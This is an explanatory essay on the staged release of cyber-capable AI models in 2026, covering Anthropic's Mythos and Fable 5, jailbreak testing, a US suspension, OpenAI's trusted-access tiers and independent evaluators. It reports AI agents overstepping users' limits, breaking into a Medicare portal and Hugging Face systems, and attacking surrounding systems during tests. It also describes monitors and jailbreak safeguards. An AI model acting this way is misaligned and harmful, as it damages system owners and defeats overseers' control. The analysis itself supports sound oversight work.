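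Developers have therefore begun to stage access by user. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by model size, giving everyone a weaker version first. With the security models of 2026, a few trusted users get the full capability first, and everyone else waits or gets a restricted version. The choice of first users matters because switching off a model cannot undo an attack or return stolen records, which is the kind of irreversible harm that critics of iterative deployment worry about.

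### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

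Anthropic released the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same skills soon, and thought some of those developers might be less careful about who used them. It could not prevent this, but it could give defenders a head start. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

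Anthropic also planned to try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model before relying on them for one like Mythos. This is a way to find weak points while failures would do less harm. But success with the weaker model is only partial evidence that the safeguards will work on a stronger one, because people will have more to gain from getting past them and will try harder.

### More flaws than people can fix

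Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic had also scanned open-source software itself, and published figures for each step:

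| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects scanned | More than 1,000 |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

(Some reports went out unchecked because maintainers asked for them directly, so the last two rows are not simply subsets of the rows above.)

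About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers had patched just 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported (last two rows). Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it was missing some unannounced patches. But open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

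The number of flaws found is a process measure, while the outcome that matters is how many attacks fail or never happen, which nobody can count directly. The number of flaws patched is a better guide than the number found, because a flaw that Anthropic has found but nobody has fixed is still open to attack. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting to be reported, and that list would be very valuable to a thief.

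### From closed programme to public model in nine weeks

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a general release would need very robust safeguards, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet.

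A week later, Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient to launching publicly. Anthropic credited several months of work. The safeguards may well have been almost finished on 2 June, but outsiders cannot tell from the two announcements what result changed the company's mind.

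Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable 5 comes with classifiers that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and at first only Project Glasswing partners could use it.

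Anthropic set the classifiers to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. They were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, though the rate was presumably much higher among biologists and security workers. To investigate attacks spread over many requests, the company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, which gives those customers less privacy.

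Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours. Attackers no more skilled than the testers could therefore find up to 30 in 10,000 hours after launch. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

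Anthropic acknowledged that preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible. It hoped to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on monitoring after launch as well as testing before it.

### A government-ordered suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

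In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It did support giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

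Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including two from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5. If so, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, and users lost access for almost three weeks during the suspension for a small gain in safety. Anthropic made this comparison itself and had an interest in restoring the model, although it says that government testers also judged its safeguards to be extremely strong.

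The government lifted the order on 30 June, after working with Anthropic for two weeks. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described this work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic withdrew the models quickly, but nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify that. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would take account of how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can learn it. A shared scale would make it harder to overreact to a minor flaw, but governments may use it to judge the same developers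 who are writing it.

### OpenAI's wider circle

OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Under it, people who verify their identity and do legitimate security work get fewer refusals. In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview.

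OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives a principled reason for the difference. OpenAI does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A small hospital or a volunteer programmer can be attacked just as a bank can, but is unlikely to be on a list of launch partners. OpenAI prefers to use standard identity checks and automate them over time.

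By May, there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

| Model | Users | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with ordinary safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger checks | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences |

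Giving more people access helps more defenders but also gives criminals more accounts to steal. Suppose each approved account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 5 percent with 50 accounts and over 99 percent with 5,000. Approving 5,000 accounts is therefore sensible only if OpenAI can detect a stolen account quickly, or if a thief could do little harm with it.

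OpenAI seems to have taken the second point seriously. In August it replaced its tiers with Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for specialists. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models carry out requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue, while the specialist model in Daybreak Red completed 95 percent. Most of the danger therefore lies in Daybreak Red, the smaller group. From September, OpenAI required individual members to use hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal.

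The two companies' programmes now look more alike than they did in April. In October, Anthropic moved its Project Glasswing partners into its own three-tier programme, which security teams can apply to join.

### A pause during internal use

Vetting users does not help if the model itself does something nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that when its own staff began using a model built to work alone for long periods, the model sometimes overstepped users' limits to finish a task. OpenAI's tests had missed this because they were designed around models that gave up sooner.

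OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks and let users see more of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look harmless can add up to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to check it.

OpenAI then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated every one they missed as low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

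OpenAI followed the cycle well here, and the model would probably have done more damage if it had first misbehaved in customers' hands. The evidence that the fixes worked is weaker. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying failures it already knew about, and did not publish how many. A monitor can do well on those and still miss a new kind of failure, as the original tests did.

When OpenAI published this account on 20 July, it had not yet discovered that another of its agents had broken into a government website in Australia a month earlier.

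### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a portal run by the agency Services Australia for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

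OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent had done no research that would justify the risk to Services Australia, which had not agreed to any test.

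The breach took place on 18 June in the United States, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 55 days later. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident led OpenAI to review billions of past test and training runs, and it might not have found the June breach otherwise.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public on 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account once its investigation was complete, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A month is a long time to leave the owner of a vulnerable website uninformed, because someone else could have used the same flaw.

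The government was also slow. Services Australia read the email the next day but did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The public learned of the breach later that month, when Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed non-public files. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious at OpenAI's delay. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

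The incident exposes a gap in staged release. An agent with internet access can reach anyone's website during a company's own tests, yet developers usually treat the period before release as safe because they assume it exposes no one to the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concedes that the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its most important training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

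### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests of its strongest models. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, a substantial amount for a company short of computing power.

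OpenAI also delayed its next major model, Astra. In September it rated Astra's cybersecurity skills "Critical", making Astra the first model to reach that level under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company decided to release Astra with safeguards but to give access to its advanced security skills first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue members.

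OpenAI based one of its tests for Astra on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard security tasks and checked whether they attacked surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that Fortune (2026) says took part in the Hugging Face breach, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This large improvement is a good example of learning from one system to the next. OpenAI did not publish the number of tests, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to estimate how often Astra might still misbehave.

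### Evaluators inside the companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers. Both companies have recently let outsiders look more closely. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

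*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in mid-November, describes the company's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first results suggest that such access is worth having. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. An outsider relying on that report would have had a less accurate idea of how quickly the next model was coming.

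But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop, while METR depends on the company for its access, as OpenAI's partners did with GPT-2. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

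### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants some of these checks to become law, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers, and would let the government block risky training. The legislation would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

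The waiting period would apply to a developer's internal use of a model, which ordinary release rules don't cover. Long before customers use a model, it can affect its successor, for example by writing the successor's training code. If the model has a hidden fault, it could pass the fault on or weaken the tests meant to catch it. A wait would give people time to study the model before deciding whether to let it do that work.

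OpenAI's experience gives some idea of whether 60 to 90 days is long enough. The company took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach, so a 60-day wait starting on the day of the breach could have left as little as five days to respond. OpenAI found the breach only because it searched old records after another incident. A waiting period is useful only if someone looks for problems during it, so it makes sense to give evaluators access to the records for that time.

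Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. The objection has some merit for the required assessments and evaluators, which a small developer would find harder to afford than Anthropic would. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would most hurt companies that had just built a much stronger model, probably including Anthropic. A harder problem for Amodei is that an American law would not slow down developers in other countries.

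### How much time a limited release buys

On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may have needed less time. On 7 August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it decided that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level. The two companies use different scales, so the models may not have been equally capable. OpenAI also put safeguards on Astra, and the more important deadline for defenders is the day someone releases such a model without safeguards or publishes weights from which users can remove them.

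Before that deadline, defenders would be limited by how fast they can fix flaws rather than how fast they can find them. From its checks so far, Anthropic projected that its open-source scans had already turned up nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 by late May. To fix the remaining 3,825 or so, they would have to patch about 320 a month to finish within 12 months, or about 640 a month to finish within six. The pace should rise as reports go out, but it would have to rise a great deal, and users would still have to install the patches.

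Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product used a model that was already public to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities of all kinds in three weeks. The head start therefore helps organisations with paid engineers more than it helps the volunteers whose code those organisations often depend on.

Partial patching may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and defenders have a 90 percent chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that they fix all ten is only 35 percent. It falls to about 1 in 1,000 if the chance of fixing each flaw is 50 percent, and rises to 90 percent if that chance is 99 percent. In some systems, though, an attacker has to combine several flaws, so a single patch can stop the attack.

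Limited release was still better than giving everyone Mythos Preview in April, when Anthropic had no adequate safeguards and attackers would have got the model at the same time as defenders. It was probably also better than keeping the model secret, since the flaws already existed and rivals were going to find them. But Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced defensive tools, and about 200 organisations had them. By its lower estimate, six months remained, and reaching the rest depended less on admitting more partners than on paying people to write, check and install patches.
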